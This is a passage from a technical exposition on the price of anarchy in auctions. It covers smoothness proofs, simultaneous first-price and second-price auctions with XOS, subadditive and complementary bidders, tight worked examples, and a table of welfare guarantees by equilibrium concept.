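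The same change doesn't work for the all-pay auction. A bidder with a low value who bids uniformly between 0 and that value pays half of it on average and usually loses, so her utility from deviating can be negative. In 2017, Roughgarden and colleagues left open the price of anarchy of single-item all-pay auctions with correlated values.

Private deviations first appeared in work by Lucier and Paes Leme on the generalised second-price auction, a format for selling advertising positions on search pages. The slots receive different numbers of clicks, the highest bidder gets the best slot, the next gets the second-best, and each pays the next-highest bid per click. Number the bidders from the highest value per click to the lowest, and let α_i be the clicks of the *i*-th best slot, which is the one bidder *i* gets in the optimal allocation. Suppose bidder *i* switches to bidding v_i/2. If she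 gets slot *i* or a better one, she pays at most half her value per click and earns at least α_i v_i/2. If she gets a worse one, whoever held slot *i* before must have bid at least v_i/2. In both cases her utility is at least

α_i v_i/2 − α_i · (the bid that held slot *i*).

If no bidder overbids, the subtracted terms add up to at most the equilibrium welfare. Twice the equilibrium welfare is therefore at least half the optimum, so equilibrium welfare is at least a quarter of the optimum. Caragiannis and colleagues later raised this bound to 0.342. Both bounds hold for every correlated prior.

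#### Why 63% is exact under correlation

For the single-item first-price auction, 1 − 1/e is the best possible guarantee that covers all priors. An example needs only three bidders. Alice always values the item at 1. Carol and Dave both value it at the same random number *x*, and each of them knows that the other has the same value. The probability that *x* is at most *y* is

(1/e)/(1 − y), for y between 0 and 1 − 1/e.

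This is the distribution of the common bid in the coarse correlated equilibrium that leaves the seller with 26% of the item's value.

Carol and Dave both bid *x*. Neither can gain, because a lower bid loses to the other and a higher one could only win at a loss. Alice faces the same random highest bid as each bidder in that equilibrium, so again every fixed bid up to 1 − 1/e earns her 1/e on average, and any higher bid earns less. Bidding 0 is therefore among her best replies. (She wins ties here, but under another rule a bid slightly above 0 does almost as well.) If she always bids 0, she wins only when *x* is 0, which happens with probability 1/e. Otherwise Carol or Dave gets the item, and welfare is only *x*. Since *x* averages 1 − 2/e, expected welfare is

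1/e + (1 − 2/e) = 1 − 1/e,

while the optimum is always 1. Alice could earn just as much by bidding 0.632 every time, and the outcome would then be efficient, but the price of anarchy counts the worst equilibrium.

Correlation reduces welfare here because Alice's rivals, Carol and Dave, each know that the other will bid *x*, so neither can bid less than their value. If their values were independent, both would usually bid below their values, and Alice would have more to gain by bidding higher. Jin and Lu explain in *Settling the Efficiency of the First-Price Auction* that the smoothness argument for this auction ignores the independence of values and so cannot prove a guarantee above 1 − 1/e. Using independence raises the exact guarantee for product priors to 1 − 1/e², or about 86%.

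## Many items sold at once

When one item is for sale, a smoothness proof requires finding a good bid only for the bidder with the highest value. When a seller auctions many items separately, a bidder must bid separately on each item in the bundle she wants, and she may win only part of it. For XOS bidders, the single-item guarantee still holds without any loss.

### Composing single-item auctions

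In their composition theorem, Syrgkanis and Tardos proved that if each of several auctions is (λ, μ)-smooth and every bidder has an XOS valuation across them, then running them simultaneously gives a mechanism that is also (λ, μ)-smooth.

The proof replaces each XOS valuation by one of the additive valuations behind it. Let O_i be the bundle that bidder *i* gets in an optimal allocation. One of her additive valuations gives O_i its exact value. Call it her plan w_i, and let w_ij be the amount it assigns to item *j*. Then

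w_i(O_i) = v_i(O_i), and w_i(S) ≤ v_i(S) for every bundle S.

1. Take the auction for item *j* alone, and imagine that each bidder *i* values the item at w_ij. This auction is smooth, so the bidders have deviations whose imagined utilities add up to at least λ times the highest w_ij, minus μ times the revenue from item *j*.
2. In the real auction, each bidder makes her deviations for all the items at once. If she wins a bundle S, it is worth v_i(S) to her, which is at least w_i(S). Her real utility is therefore at least the sum of her imagined utilities.
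3. Adding up over bidders and items gives

   Σ u_i(a_i*, b_−i) ≥ λ Σ_j max_i w_ij − μ R(b).

4. The highest w_ij for an item is at least the amount in the plan of the bidder who holds that item in the optimal allocation. Those amounts add up to Σ w_i(O_i) = Opt, so the right-hand side is at least λ Opt − μ R(b).

Suppose Alice values item A or item B alone at 8 and the pair at 10. Her plans are (8 for A, 2 for B) and (2 for A, 8 for B). Bob values each item at 1. The optimal allocation gives Alice both items, for a welfare of 10, compared with 9 if they split them. Both plans add up to the pair's full value, so we can use the first. Alice's half-value deviation is to bid 4 on A and 1 on B. For the smoothness inequality to hold, she must earn at least 5 minus the sum of Bob's bids.

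If Bob bids 3 on A and 0.50 on B, Alice wins both items, pays 5 and earns 5, which is more than the required 1.50. If Bob bids 5 on A and 0.50 on B, she wins only B. B counts for 2 in her plan but is worth 8 to her without A, so she earns 7 instead of the planned 1. Step 2 holds because losing part of the bundle never makes the rest worth less than its value in the plan. Bidding half of each item's separate value, 4 on each, would not work. If Bob bid nothing, she would pay 8 for a pair worth 10 and earn 2 instead of the required 5.

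A single-item first-price auction is (1 − 1/e, 1)-smooth, so simultaneous first-price auctions with XOS bidders are too. The deviations in the smoothness proof depend on the valuations and not on anyone's bids, so every coarse correlated equilibrium has at least 63% of the optimal welfare. By the extension theorem, the same bound holds for every Bayes-Nash equilibrium under a product prior.

The bound does not extend to correlated values, because a bidder's plan depends on her bundle in the optimal allocation, which depends on the other bidders' values.

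The component auctions can differ. The first-price auction is (1/2, 1)-smooth, like the all-pay auction, so when XOS bidders face some sellers of each kind, equilibrium welfare is at least half of the optimum. A component can also sell several items and accept bids on bundles. Syrgkanis and Tardos consider first-price auctions in which each seller allocates greedily. If the greedy rule always achieves at least 1/c of the best allocation's value, equilibrium welfare is at least 1/(c + 0.58) of the optimum, or about 39% for c = 2. Items from the same seller may be complements, as long as bidders have XOS valuations across sellers.

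The bound is weaker when the items are sold one after another. If a bidder values the items she wins only as much as the best one among them, the theorem for sequential auctions raises μ by 1, which lowers the guarantee for first-price auctions from 63% to 32%.

### Subadditive bidders

A subadditive bidder may have no plan that accounts for her full value. Suppose she values one item at 2, any two at 3 and all three at 5. A plan can assign at most 3 to any pair, so it can assign at most 4.50 to all three items, which it does by assigning 1.50 to each. The shortfall here is 10%, but with *m* items it can grow to a factor of order log m. Bounds for subadditive bidders that rely on XOS valuations therefore weaken as the number of items rises.

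Feldman, Fu and colleagues avoid the plan by using a random bid. O is the fixed bundle that the bidder wants, and *p* is the list of the highest rival bids on the items in O, which is random in equilibrium. The bidder draws a second list *q* from the same distribution, independently of *p*. She then bids *q* plus a tiny amount, to win ties, on the items in O and 0 on everything else.

She wins the items on which *q* is at least as high as *p*. If *p* and *q* were swapped, she would win the remaining items, where *p* is higher. The two sets together make up O, so by subadditivity their values add up to at least v(O). Since *p* and *q* are independent and have the same distribution, swapping them does not change the expected value of the bundle she wins. That expected value is therefore at least v(O)/2.

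Suppose she has the valuation above, the rivals' highest bids are 0.80, 0.70 and 1.00, and she draws bids of 1.20, 0.40 and 0.90. She wins the first item, worth 2. If the two lists were swapped, she would win the other two items, together worth 3. The two cases are equally likely, so the average value is 2.50, half of 5.

Her payment is at most the sum of her bids, which has the same average as the rivals' highest bids. So her expected utility from the deviation is at least

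v(O)/2 − E[p(O)].

In equilibrium she earns at least this much. The bidders' optimal bundles do not overlap, so when we sum the inequality over all bidders, the subtracted prices total at most the expected revenue. Total utility is therefore at least Opt/2 minus revenue, and adding the revenue back gives welfare of at least Opt/2.

With private values, the bidder first samples her rivals' values to choose a target bundle, then samples again to generate her bids. Both steps require independent values. Under that assumption, every Bayes-Nash equilibrium of simultaneous first-price auctions with subadditive bidders has expected welfare of at least half the expected optimum. The payment bound counts all her bids, including the losing ones, so the argument also works for simultaneous all-pay auctions, as *Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy of Simultaneous First Price Auctions* points out.

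#### Why this is not a smoothness proof

In a smoothness proof, the deviations are fixed once the valuations are, and the inequality holds for every combination of bids. Here the deviation depends on how the rivals bid in the equilibrium under study. If they bid around 1, the bidder draws bids around 1, and if they bid around 5 in another equilibrium, she draws bids around 5, so no single random bid has to work against both. Roughgarden and colleagues therefore list the result as falling outside the framework, and report that the smoothness method is only known to give a bound that shrinks logarithmically with the number of items.

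The proof still covers random bids because the bidder uses only the distribution of her rivals' bids, not the bids they draw. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no bidder can gain by switching to a bid chosen before the draw, and a random list *q* is such a bid. The rivals' bids may be correlated with one another or with her own recommendation, since the argument uses only the distribution of *p*.

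The same reasoning covers learners with fixed values if *p* is drawn from the record of past rounds. The best fixed list in hindsight does at least as well on average as the random list, so a bidder without regret earns at least v(O)/2 minus the average prices. She doesn't need to compute the distribution or draw from it.

### Examples that reach the bounds

Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Weber gave an early example of such losses in *An Example of a Multi-Object Auction Game* (1979), twenty years before the price of anarchy was introduced. They studied bidders who all value every item at 1, want only one item, and may bid on only one. They wanted to show that simultaneous auctions behave differently from isolated ones, and suggested that the spread of bids for offshore oil leases did not come from bidders' uncertainty alone.

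With two bidders and two items, as Roughgarden and colleagues work out the case, each bidder picks an item by tossing a coin and bids a random *x* on it, where the probability that the bid is at most *x* is

F(x) = x/(1 − x), for x between 0 and 1/2.

A bidder who bids *x* wins if her rival chose the other item, or chose the same one and bid less. She wins with probability 1/2 + F(x)/2 = 1/(2(1 − x)), so she earns 1/2 in expectation whatever *x* she picks. Half the time the bidders choose different items and welfare is 2. Otherwise they choose the same item, the other goes unused, and welfare is 1. Expected welfare is therefore 3/2, while the optimum is 2.

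With *n* bidders and *n* items, no one bids on a given item with probability (1 − 1/n)^n. The share of the optimum is therefore 70% for three bidders and 65% for ten, and it tends to 1 − 1/e as *n* grows. The general bound also applies to this auction, because a bidder who wants one item can make her smoothness deviation with a single bid.

The example depends on the rule that each bidder may bid on only one item. Without it, a bidder could bid 0.01 on both items. Her rival competes for only one of them, so she would always win the other and earn at least 0.98 instead of 0.50. The example is therefore not an equilibrium of the simultaneous auctions to which the composition theorem applies.

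#### A grid of items

Christodoulou and colleagues removed the restriction by arranging the items so that bidders gain nothing by spreading their bids. The smallest version has four items in a two-by-two square. Alice values a bundle at the number of columns it touches, and Bob values it at the number of rows. Both valuations are submodular.

Alice tosses a coin to choose a row and bids *x* on both its items. Bob tosses a coin to choose a column and bids *y* on both its items. Both *x* and *y* come from the same distribution F as before. In each column, Alice faces competition half the time, so a bid of *x* again wins with probability 1/(2(1 − x)) and earns her 1/2. A second bid in the same column would not help. If her higher bid wins, the second item adds nothing, and if it loses, her lower bid loses too, because Bob bids the same amount on both items in the column.

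Alice's row and Bob's column cross at one item, which goes to the higher bidder. Each also wins one uncontested item. The fourth item adds no value for either, because Alice already has an item in its column and Bob already has one in its row. Welfare is therefore always 3. The optimum is 4, which they reach if Alice gets one diagonal and Bob gets the other.

The general version has *n* bidders and nⁿ items in an *n*-dimensional grid, and each bidder bids on a random slice. An item is wasted if it lies in no bidder's slice, and this again happens with probability (1 − 1/n)^n. With three bidders and 27 items, welfare is 70% of the optimum, and the share falls towards 1 − 1/e as *n* grows. The 63% guarantee is therefore tight for submodular and XOS bidders, even for mixed Nash equilibria with known values.

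#### Two bidders with many items

For subadditive valuations, two bidders are enough to reach the bound of one half. The strong bidder values the full set of *m* items at 2 and any smaller nonempty bundle at 1. The weak bidder wants any one item and values it at v = 1/√m. The optimal allocation gives everything to the strong bidder, for a welfare of 2.

The strong bidder's valuation is that of the AND bidder from the AND-OR game, plus 1 for winning anything at all. The equilibrium has the same form as in that game. The weak bidder picks an item at random and bids *x* on it, and the strong bidder bids the same number *y* on every item. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1/m, and the probabilities that they are at most *x* and at most *y* are

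G(x) = (m − 1)x/(1 − x) and F(y) = (v − 1/m)/(v − y).

The weak bidder earns F(x)(v − x) = v − 1/m from every *x*. The strong bidder always wins the m − 1 items that her rival ignores, which are worth 1 and cost her (m − 1)y. With probability G(y) she also wins the last item and gains another 1 − y. Her expected payoff is

1 − (m − 1)y + G(y)(1 − y) = 1,

whatever *y* she chooses, and uneven bids earn her no more than that.

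The strong bidder gets m − 1 items almost for free, and competing for the last one would raise her price on all the others, so she usually doesn't compete for it. With 100 items, the weak bidder's value is 0.10 and the strong bidder bids 0 with probability 90%. When she does, the weak bidder wins one item and welfare is 1.10. Average welfare is at most 1.19, or 60% of the optimum. With 10,000 items, average welfare is at most 51% of the optimum, and this share approaches one half as the number of items grows.

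### Second-price auctions and overbidding

Simultaneous second-price auctions have the same bad equilibria as the single-item auction, in which a bidder with no value for the item can win it for free with a high bid that deters everyone else. Their guarantees therefore assume that bidders do not overbid.

The no-overbidding assumption is well justified with one item, because overbidding never beats bidding one's value, but this justification fails with several items. In an example from Feldman and colleagues, *n* bidders each want one item. The last bidder values each of the first *n* − 1 items at 1. Every other bidder favours one of those items and values both it and item *n* at slightly less than 1. The last bidder bids 1 on each of the first *n* − 1 items. Every other bidder bids 0 on the item she favours and her full value on item *n*.

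This is an equilibrium because nobody can win her own favourite item for less than 1. The last bidder gets n − 1 items for free and uses one. Welfare is just under 2, while the optimum is almost *n*. She bids a total of n − 1 for a bundle worth 1 to her, yet no other strategy is at least as good against every combination of rival bids. Assuming that bidders avoid dominated strategies would therefore not exclude this equilibrium.

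The no-overbidding assumption can also forbid sensible bids. Suppose Alice wants one of two items and values either at 1. Bob values one item at 0.90 and the other at 1.10, with a coin toss deciding which is which, and he bids his values. Alice's best reply is to bid 0.95 on both items, because she then always wins the cheaper one and earns 0.10. But her bids add up to 1.90 for a pair that is worth 1 to her. If she may not overbid, she can bid 0.95 on only one item, and she earns 0.05 on average.

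A weaker version of the assumption requires only that a bidder's expected value for what she wins be at least the expected sum of her winning bids. It allows Alice's best reply, because she wins one item with a bid of 0.95. Feldman and colleagues show that even this version sometimes rules out a bidder's best reply.

Syrgkanis and Tardos distinguish two ways of using the no-overbidding assumption. If the rules forbid overbidding, bids can form an equilibrium only because the rules exclude better replies, and those bids are not an equilibrium of the real auction. Syrgkanis and Tardos instead leave the auction unchanged and consider only its equilibria in which nobody overbids. This avoids artificial equilibria, but the auction may have no such equilibria for the guarantee to cover.

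#### The guarantee of one half

The composition argument also works for second-price auctions when bidders don't overbid. Each XOS bidder deviates by bidding her plan w_i on her optimal bundle, which never overbids. If the highest rival bid on item j is *r*, she earns w_ij − r when she wins it and 0 when she loses, so she earns at least w_ij minus the winning bid in b. Summing over items and bidders, the total utility from these deviations is at least Opt minus the sum of the winning bids, and the rest of the proof is the same as for a single second-price auction. Welfare is therefore at least Opt/2 in every coarse correlated equilibrium, and in every Bayes-Nash equilibrium with independent values. Roughgarden notes that the one-half bound is exact for submodular bidders.

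A small example reaches this bound. Alice and Bob each want one item. Alice values A at 2 and B at 1, and Bob values A at 1 and B at 2. Alice bids 1 on B and nothing on A, while Bob bids 1 on A and nothing on B. Each wins the item they value less, pays nothing, and gets a utility of 1. Alice could also win A, but she would pay 1 to raise her value from 1 to 2. Bob faces the same tradeoff with B, so neither gains by changing bids, and neither overbids. Total welfare is 2, and the maximum is 4.

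For subadditive bidders, the deviation of Feldman and colleagues must be modified, because a random draw of rival bids may exceed the bidder's value. Given a drawn list *q*, let T be the largest set of items with v(T) ≤ q(T), where v(T) is the bidder's value for T and q(T) is the sum of the drawn bids on it. The bidder bids 0 on T and follows *q* on the other items. These bids never add up to more than the bidder's value for any set of items. If the drawn bids on some nonempty set R of items outside T reached v(R), then subadditivity would give v(R ∪ T) ≤ v(R) + v(T) ≤ q(R ∪ T), and T would not be the largest such set.

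The repaired bid still earns at least v(O)/2 minus the expected prices. Setting a rival's excessive bids on T to 0 would let her win at most v(T) more, but it would also lower the total price by at least that much, so the comparison can use the reduced prices. The deviations then earn Opt/2 minus the winning bids, and without overbidding those bids add up to at most the welfare W. Therefore 2W ≥ Opt/2, which guarantees only one quarter of the optimum. In the worst example that Feldman and colleagues give, a Bayes-Nash equilibrium without overbidding in the weaker sense has a welfare of 1.94 out of 4, or 48.5%.

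### Complements

All these proofs rely on a property that fails when items are complements. The AND bidder values the full set of *m* items at 1 and anything less at 0. An additive valuation that never exceeds hers must assign 0 to every item, so it gives her no useful bidding plan. She also cannot split the set into two parts whose values add up to the value of the whole, as the subadditive argument requires.

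Hassidim and colleagues measure the damage with an *m*-item version of the AND-OR game. The OR bidder wants any one item and values it at v = 1/√m. The optimum is 1, with everything going to the AND bidder. The distributions F and G of the subadditive example also form an equilibrium here. If the AND bidder bids *y* on every item, her expected payoff is

G(y)(1 − y) − (m − 1)y = 0,

because she pays for m − 1 items whether or not she completes the set. She bids 0 with probability F(0) = 1 − 1/√m, and the OR bidder then takes an item. Welfare is therefore at most

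1/√m × 1 + 1/√m = 2/√m,

which is 20% of the optimum for 100 items and 2% for 10,000.

#### When every equilibrium is poor

Hassidim and colleagues prove that in this game sometimes every equilibrium is bad, so bidders have no better one to settle on. They first show that in equilibrium the AND bidder's bids never add up to more than 1, so fewer than half of them can exceed 2/m.

Suppose the OR bidder bids slightly more than 2/m on log₂ m randomly chosen items. Each has at least an even chance of being one of the AND bidder's low bids, so he wins at least one item with probability 1 − 1/m or more. He pays at most about 2 log₂ m/m in total. Let α be the probability that the AND bidder wins the full set in equilibrium. The OR bidder earns at most (1 − α)v, and this must be at least what the deviation would earn him:

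(1 − α)v ≥ (1 − 1/m)v − 2 log₂ m/m.

Rearranging gives α ≤ 1/m + 2 log₂ m/(mv). Welfare is at most v + α.

The theorem and its proof use different values of *v*. The theorem refers back to v = 1/√m, but the proof sets v = √(log₂ m/m), which is slightly larger. With the larger value, welfare in every equilibrium is at most

3√(log₂ m/m) + 1/m.

The paper states the bound without the 1/m, because its proof counts only half of the OR bidder's possible payment. For 10,000 items, the bound is about 11% of the optimum either way. The argument also works for v = 1/√m, but gives the weaker bound (1 + 2 log₂ m)/√m + 1/m, which is about 28% for 10,000 items. Both bounds tend to 0 as m grows, so with enough items even the best equilibrium reaches only a tiny fraction of the optimum.

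An auction with an efficient equilibrium can also have a very inefficient one. Hassidim and colleagues place *m* items in a square with ℓ = √m rows and columns. Each row and each column has one bidder, who wants exactly those items and values the set at ℓ. A price of 1 per item supports a pure equilibrium in which all the row bidders win, and welfare is ℓ². There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each bidder draws one number at random and bids it on all of her items. Every row shares an item with every column, so a bidder gets her full set only if she outbids everyone of the other kind. On average, at most two bidders do. With 100 items, expected welfare is therefore at most 20, compared with 100 in the pure equilibrium.

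Hassidim and colleagues conclude that, even for arbitrary valuations, every mixed or coarse correlated equilibrium with m items achieves at least 1/(4m) of the optimal welfare. For 100 items this is 0.25%, far below the 20% in their example. The bound follows from a deviation in which a bidder bids twice the expected total price of her optimal bundle on each item in it. With probability at least one half, the actual total price is no higher than that, and she wins the whole bundle.

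#### Could another simple auction do better?

Roughgarden showed that simple auctions in general, not just first-price ones, can have approximate equilibria with poor welfare when items are complements. Here "simple" means that the number of bids each bidder submits grows less than exponentially with the number of items. His argument considers bidders who each know only their own valuation and exchange messages to find a good allocation. Dobzinski, Nisan and Schapira had proved that, for general valuations, securing any fixed share of the optimal welfare this way requires a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of items. Roughgarden showed that bidders can find an approximate equilibrium of a simple auction with far fewer bits. If such equilibria always secured a fixed share of the optimal welfare, bidders could therefore find a good allocation with fewer bits than the earlier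 result requires, which is a contradiction.

No simple auction guarantees a constant share of the optimum when bidders have complements. For subadditive bidders, the same method rules out guarantees above one half, which simultaneous first-price auctions achieve. For XOS bidders, the limit is again 1 − 1/e. For submodular bidders, the method rules out only guarantees above about 82%, so another simple format might improve on 63%. These impossibility results apply to approximate equilibria, in which bidders may fall short of their best reply by an arbitrarily small amount. The grid and the two-bidder example use exact equilibria, but they concern particular auction formats.

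## How far the guarantee falls as the equilibrium concept widens

The worst-case share of the optimal welfare cannot rise as the equilibrium concept widens, but where and how far it falls depends on the auction. In a first-price auction for one item, it stays at 100% for pure, mixed and correlated equilibrium, then drops to 63% for coarse correlated equilibrium. When bidders compete for many items at once, it drops to 63% at mixed equilibrium. In simultaneous second-price auctions without overbidding, it is the same for pure equilibrium as for the wider concepts.

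The table gives the worst-case share for each equilibrium concept. The pure column covers only markets that have a pure equilibrium. Where an entry is a range, its limits follow from neighbouring results.

| Auction | Pure | Mixed | Correlated | Coarse correlated | Bayes-Nash, independent values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, one item | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.632 | 0.865 |
| The same, no overbidding | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.814 | 0.865 |
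| All-pay, one item | none exists | 0.844 | 0.5 to 0.844 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.844 |
| Simultaneous first-price, submodular or XOS | 1 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| Simultaneous first-price, subadditive | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Simultaneous first-price, complements, *m* items | 1 | at most 2/√m | at most 2/√m | at most 2/√m | at most 2/√m |
| Simultaneous second-price, XOS, no overbidding | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
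| Simultaneous first-price, additive, one multiplier per bidder | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.632 |

### One item with known values

Feldman and colleagues prove that in a correlated equilibrium of the first-price auction, the price never falls below the second-highest value v_2, since otherwise one of the two strongest bidders could gain by raising her low bids. A bidder whose value is below the highest value v_1 therefore never profits from winning. She also never pays more than her value, because her average utility would then be negative and she would do better to bid 0. So she can win only if her value and the price are both v_2.

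Suppose that with probability δ > 0 the item goes to a bidder without the highest value. The highest-value bidder could then bid v_2 + ε whenever her recommendation is v_2 or less. She would win all the sales she now loses, at a profit of v_1 − v_2 − ε each, and would pay at most ε more on the sales she already wins, since none of those were for less than v_2. For small ε she gains, so δ must be 0 and the item always goes to a bidder with the highest value.

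This deviation depends on the recommendation, and a coarse correlated equilibrium does not have to withstand it. Suppose Bob values the item at 1 and Alice values it at 0. A mediator draws *x* from the distribution of the equilibrium that leaves the seller with 26% of the item's value,

F(x) = (1/e)/(1 − x), for x between 0 and 1 − 1/e,

and both bid *x*. When *x* is 0, which happens 37% of the time, Alice gets the item for nothing. Otherwise Bob gets it and pays *x*. He wins with probability 1 − 1/e and pays 1 − 2/e on average, so his utility is 1/e, which is also what any fixed bid up to 1 − 1/e would earn him. Alice could win more often only by paying for something worthless to her. Neither gains from a fixed bid, and welfare is 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632 of the optimum.

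#### A proof from the distribution of prices

The smoothness argument shows that no coarse correlated equilibrium is worse than this. *Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy of Simultaneous First Price Auctions* derives the same figure for mixed equilibria in another way, and its calculation also works here. Let Bob have the highest value, 1, let α be his equilibrium utility, and let F now be the distribution of the winning price in any coarse correlated equilibrium. As in the revenue bound for two equal bidders, the coarse condition requires

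F(x) ≤ α/(1 − x),

so the average price is at least 1 − α + α ln α. Welfare is at least Bob's utility plus the revenue, or 1 + α ln α, which is lowest at α = 1/e, where it equals 1 − 1/e.

The proof uses only Bob's equilibrium condition, not Alice's, so it allows for a rival who values the item at 0 and still bids up to 0.632.

#### A small example without overbidding

Alice's bids in that equilibrium are hard to defend because she often bids more than the item is worth to her and avoids a loss only because Bob wins those ties. Feldman and colleagues ask how bad a coarse correlated equilibrium can be if nobody overbids. In their example, Alice values the item at 1 and Bob values it at 2. A mediator draws one of six rows, and both bidders bid almost exactly the price in that row, with the winner bidding a tiny amount more.

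| Probability | Price | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | Alice |
| 2% | 0.10 | Alice |
| 3% | 0.50 | Bob |
| 11% | 0.80 | Bob |
| 19% | 0.90 | Bob |
| 63% | 1.00 | Bob |

Alice's expected utility is 0.02 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.038. Fixed bids just above 0, 0.10, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.90 would earn her 0.020, 0.036, 0.035, 0.036 and 0.037. (The paper prints the last figure as 0.37, but that is her chance of winning with that bid, and her payoff is a tenth of it.) Bob's expected utility is 1.016. He could win every time by bidding 1, but that would earn him only 1.00, and any lower fixed bid would earn him at most 0.41.

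Alice wins 4% of the time, so welfare is 1.96, or 98% of the optimum. Revenue is 0.906, whereas every correlated equilibrium brings in at least 1. The rows do not form a correlated equilibrium because Bob, when told to bid 0, would instead bid a cent and win an item worth 2 to him.

#### The worst case without overbidding

Now scale the values so that Bob's is 1 and Alice's is some v < 1, and let β be Alice's equilibrium utility. If nobody overbids, two more conditions join the inequality for Bob. He can bid just above *v* and win every time, so

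α ≥ 1 − v.

Alice must not gain from a fixed bid either, so

F(x) ≤ β/(v − x).

Welfare is at least α + β plus the average price, which is lowest when F is as large as the two inequalities allow.

If β is at least vα, Alice's inequality is never the stricter one, so welfare is at least 1 + β + α ln α. Since β ≥ vα ≥ (1 − α)α, this is at least 1 + α(1 − α) + α ln α, which never falls below 0.838.

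If β is smaller than vα, Alice's inequality is the stricter one for prices below (vα − β)/(α − β), and Bob's is stricter above that. Integrating the two pieces gives

welfare ≥ 1 + β + α ln[(α − β)/(1 − v)] + β ln[β(1 − v)/(v(α − β))].

The right-hand side rises with *v*, so the worst case has the smallest *v* that the no-overbidding condition permits, v = 1 − α. Minimising over β then gives β = α(1 − α)/(1 + (e − 1)α), and the bound becomes

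1 + α ln[eα/(1 + (e − 1)α)].

Its minimum is 0.8136, at α ≈ 0.274. Every coarse correlated equilibrium without overbidding therefore reaches at least 81% of the optimum.

In one equilibrium that reaches the bound, Alice's value is about 0.726. Both bidders always bid the same number, drawn from the extreme distribution F, and Bob wins 32% of the time. The prices at which he wins must give him a utility of exactly 0.274. He would earn 0.296 if he won at the lowest 32% of prices and 0.106 if he won at the highest 32%, so some band of prices in between gives him 0.274. Alice then automatically gets her 0.135.

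The no-overbidding condition helps because Bob can always win by bidding slightly more than Alice's value. If the item is worth little to her, that bid secures him nearly its full value. If it is worth a lot to her, little welfare is lost when she wins, so the worst case is in between. With values 1 and 2, welfare can fall to about 84% of the optimum, so the six rows are a mild example. With values 1 and 10, it can fall only to about 96%. Without the condition, it can fall to 63% however little the item is worth to Alice.

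Revenue recovers as the gap between the bidders' values widens, even if they may overbid. Suppose Alice's value is 1 and Bob's grows. If the price were often well below 1, Alice would have to win sometimes, because otherwise she would gain by bidding slightly below 1. But if Bob's value were enormous, he would pay a great deal to avoid losing those sales. Feldman and colleagues conclude that revenue approaches Alice's value.

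#### All-pay auctions

In the all-pay auction, mixed equilibria achieve at least 84.4% of the optimal welfare. For coarse correlated equilibria, the guarantee falls to the one half given by smoothness, and Kroll and colleagues show that this bound is tight even with a single item.

A simple construction comes arbitrarily close to the bound of 1/2. Bob values the item at 1, and each of *n* rivals values it at 1/2. A mediator picks one rival at random, who bids a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and everyone else bids 0. The chosen rival always wins, and she pays 1/2 on average for something worth 1/2 to her. If Bob always bid *y*, he would win with probability *y* but pay *y* whether or not he won, so he would gain nothing. A rival who always made the same bid could gain at most 1/(2n), because the others all bid 0 only when the mediator picks her, which happens with probability 1/n.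 This gain shrinks to zero as the number of rivals grows, while welfare stays at 1/2.

### One item with independent private values

Bayes-Nash equilibrium allows private values, so it does not belong to the same chain. In a first-price auction with a product prior, its worst case lies between those of correlated and coarse correlated equilibrium. Syrgkanis and Tardos proved a guarantee of 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.632, which Hoy, Taggart and Wang raised to 0.743 in 2018. An example found by Hartline, Hoy and Taggart in 2014 had shown that the guarantee cannot exceed 0.869. Jin and Lu proved in 2022 that the exact figure is 1 − 1/e² ≈ 0.865.

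#### The worst prior

In the worst case, Bob always values the item at 1 and faces a large crowd of identical weak bidders. Each of them nearly always has a value of 0, but the highest value in the crowd is positive 46% of the time and can be as high as 0.73. The equilibrium is easiest to describe with a parameter *t* that runs from 1 to 2:

- A weak bidder whose value is 1 − t e^(2−2t) bids 1 − t² e^(2−2t).
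- The highest bid in the crowd is at most this amount with probability (4/t²) e^(2t−4).
- Bob's bid is at most this amount with probability t²/4.

At t = 1.5, for example, a weak bidder with a value of 0.448 bids 0.172. If hers is the highest bid in the crowd, she beats Bob 56% of the time.

Bob's payoff from a bid is his profit if he wins times his chance of winning, which is

t² e^(2−2t) · (4/t²) e^(2t−4) = 4/e² ≈ 0.541

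for every *t*, so he is content to randomise. When a weak bidder wins, the loss is the difference between Bob's value and hers, t e^(2−2t). Multiplying this by her chance of beating Bob and averaging over the crowd's highest bid gives

∫ 2(t − 1)/e² dt = 1/e²,

with the integral running from 1 to 2. The crowd wins about a third of the time, and welfare is 1 − 1/e². The figure is a limit, which the equilibria approach as the crowd grows.

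#### Why a crowd is worse than one rival

If B_k is the distribution of bidder *k*'s bids, then a bidder who finds it optimal to bid *b* must have the value

v = b + 1/(the sum of B_k′(b)/B_k(b) over her rivals).

More rivals make the sum larger and the value behind a given bid smaller, because a bidder who faces more competition shades her bid less. In the example, a bidder in the crowd who bids 0.172 has a value of 0.448. If one rival made all the crowd's bids, he would compete only with Bob, and he would bid 0.172 only if his value were about 0.586. Bob would face the same bids and lose equally often in both cases, but he would lose to bidders with lower values when facing the crowd, so welfare would be lower.

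The proof makes a series of such replacements. Jin and Lu describe an equilibrium by its bid distributions alone, and the formula above recovers the values and bidding rules from them. They then transform an arbitrary equilibrium step by step, never raising the ratio, until only equilibria with one strong bidder and a crowd remain. Finally, they find the worst of these.

The smoothness method does not use the independence of values, so it could not have reached this figure. It also uses only one bidder's possible responses to the bids he faces, not the fact that those bids must be optimal for the bidders who made them. The new proof uses the equilibrium conditions of all bidders, but it is much longer and specific to one auction format.

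### Many items

In simultaneous first-price auctions with XOS or subadditive bidders, the guarantee falls only when the equilibrium concept widens from pure to mixed equilibria. *Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy of Simultaneous First Price Auctions* points out that the guarantee is the same for mixed, correlated, coarse correlated and Bayes-Nash equilibria. A bound for coarse correlated equilibria of these auctions can therefore be as strong as one for mixed equilibria alone.

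The grid of items explains the difference from the single-item case. Each of the *n* bidders there bids on a randomly chosen slice, so each rival ignores a given item with probability (n − 1)/n. A bid of *x* on that item wins with probability

((n − 1)/n)^(n−1)/(1 − x),

which approaches (1/e)/(1 − x) as *n* grows. This is the price distribution that a mediator had to create with identical bids when only one item was for sale. With many items, independent bids are enough to create it.

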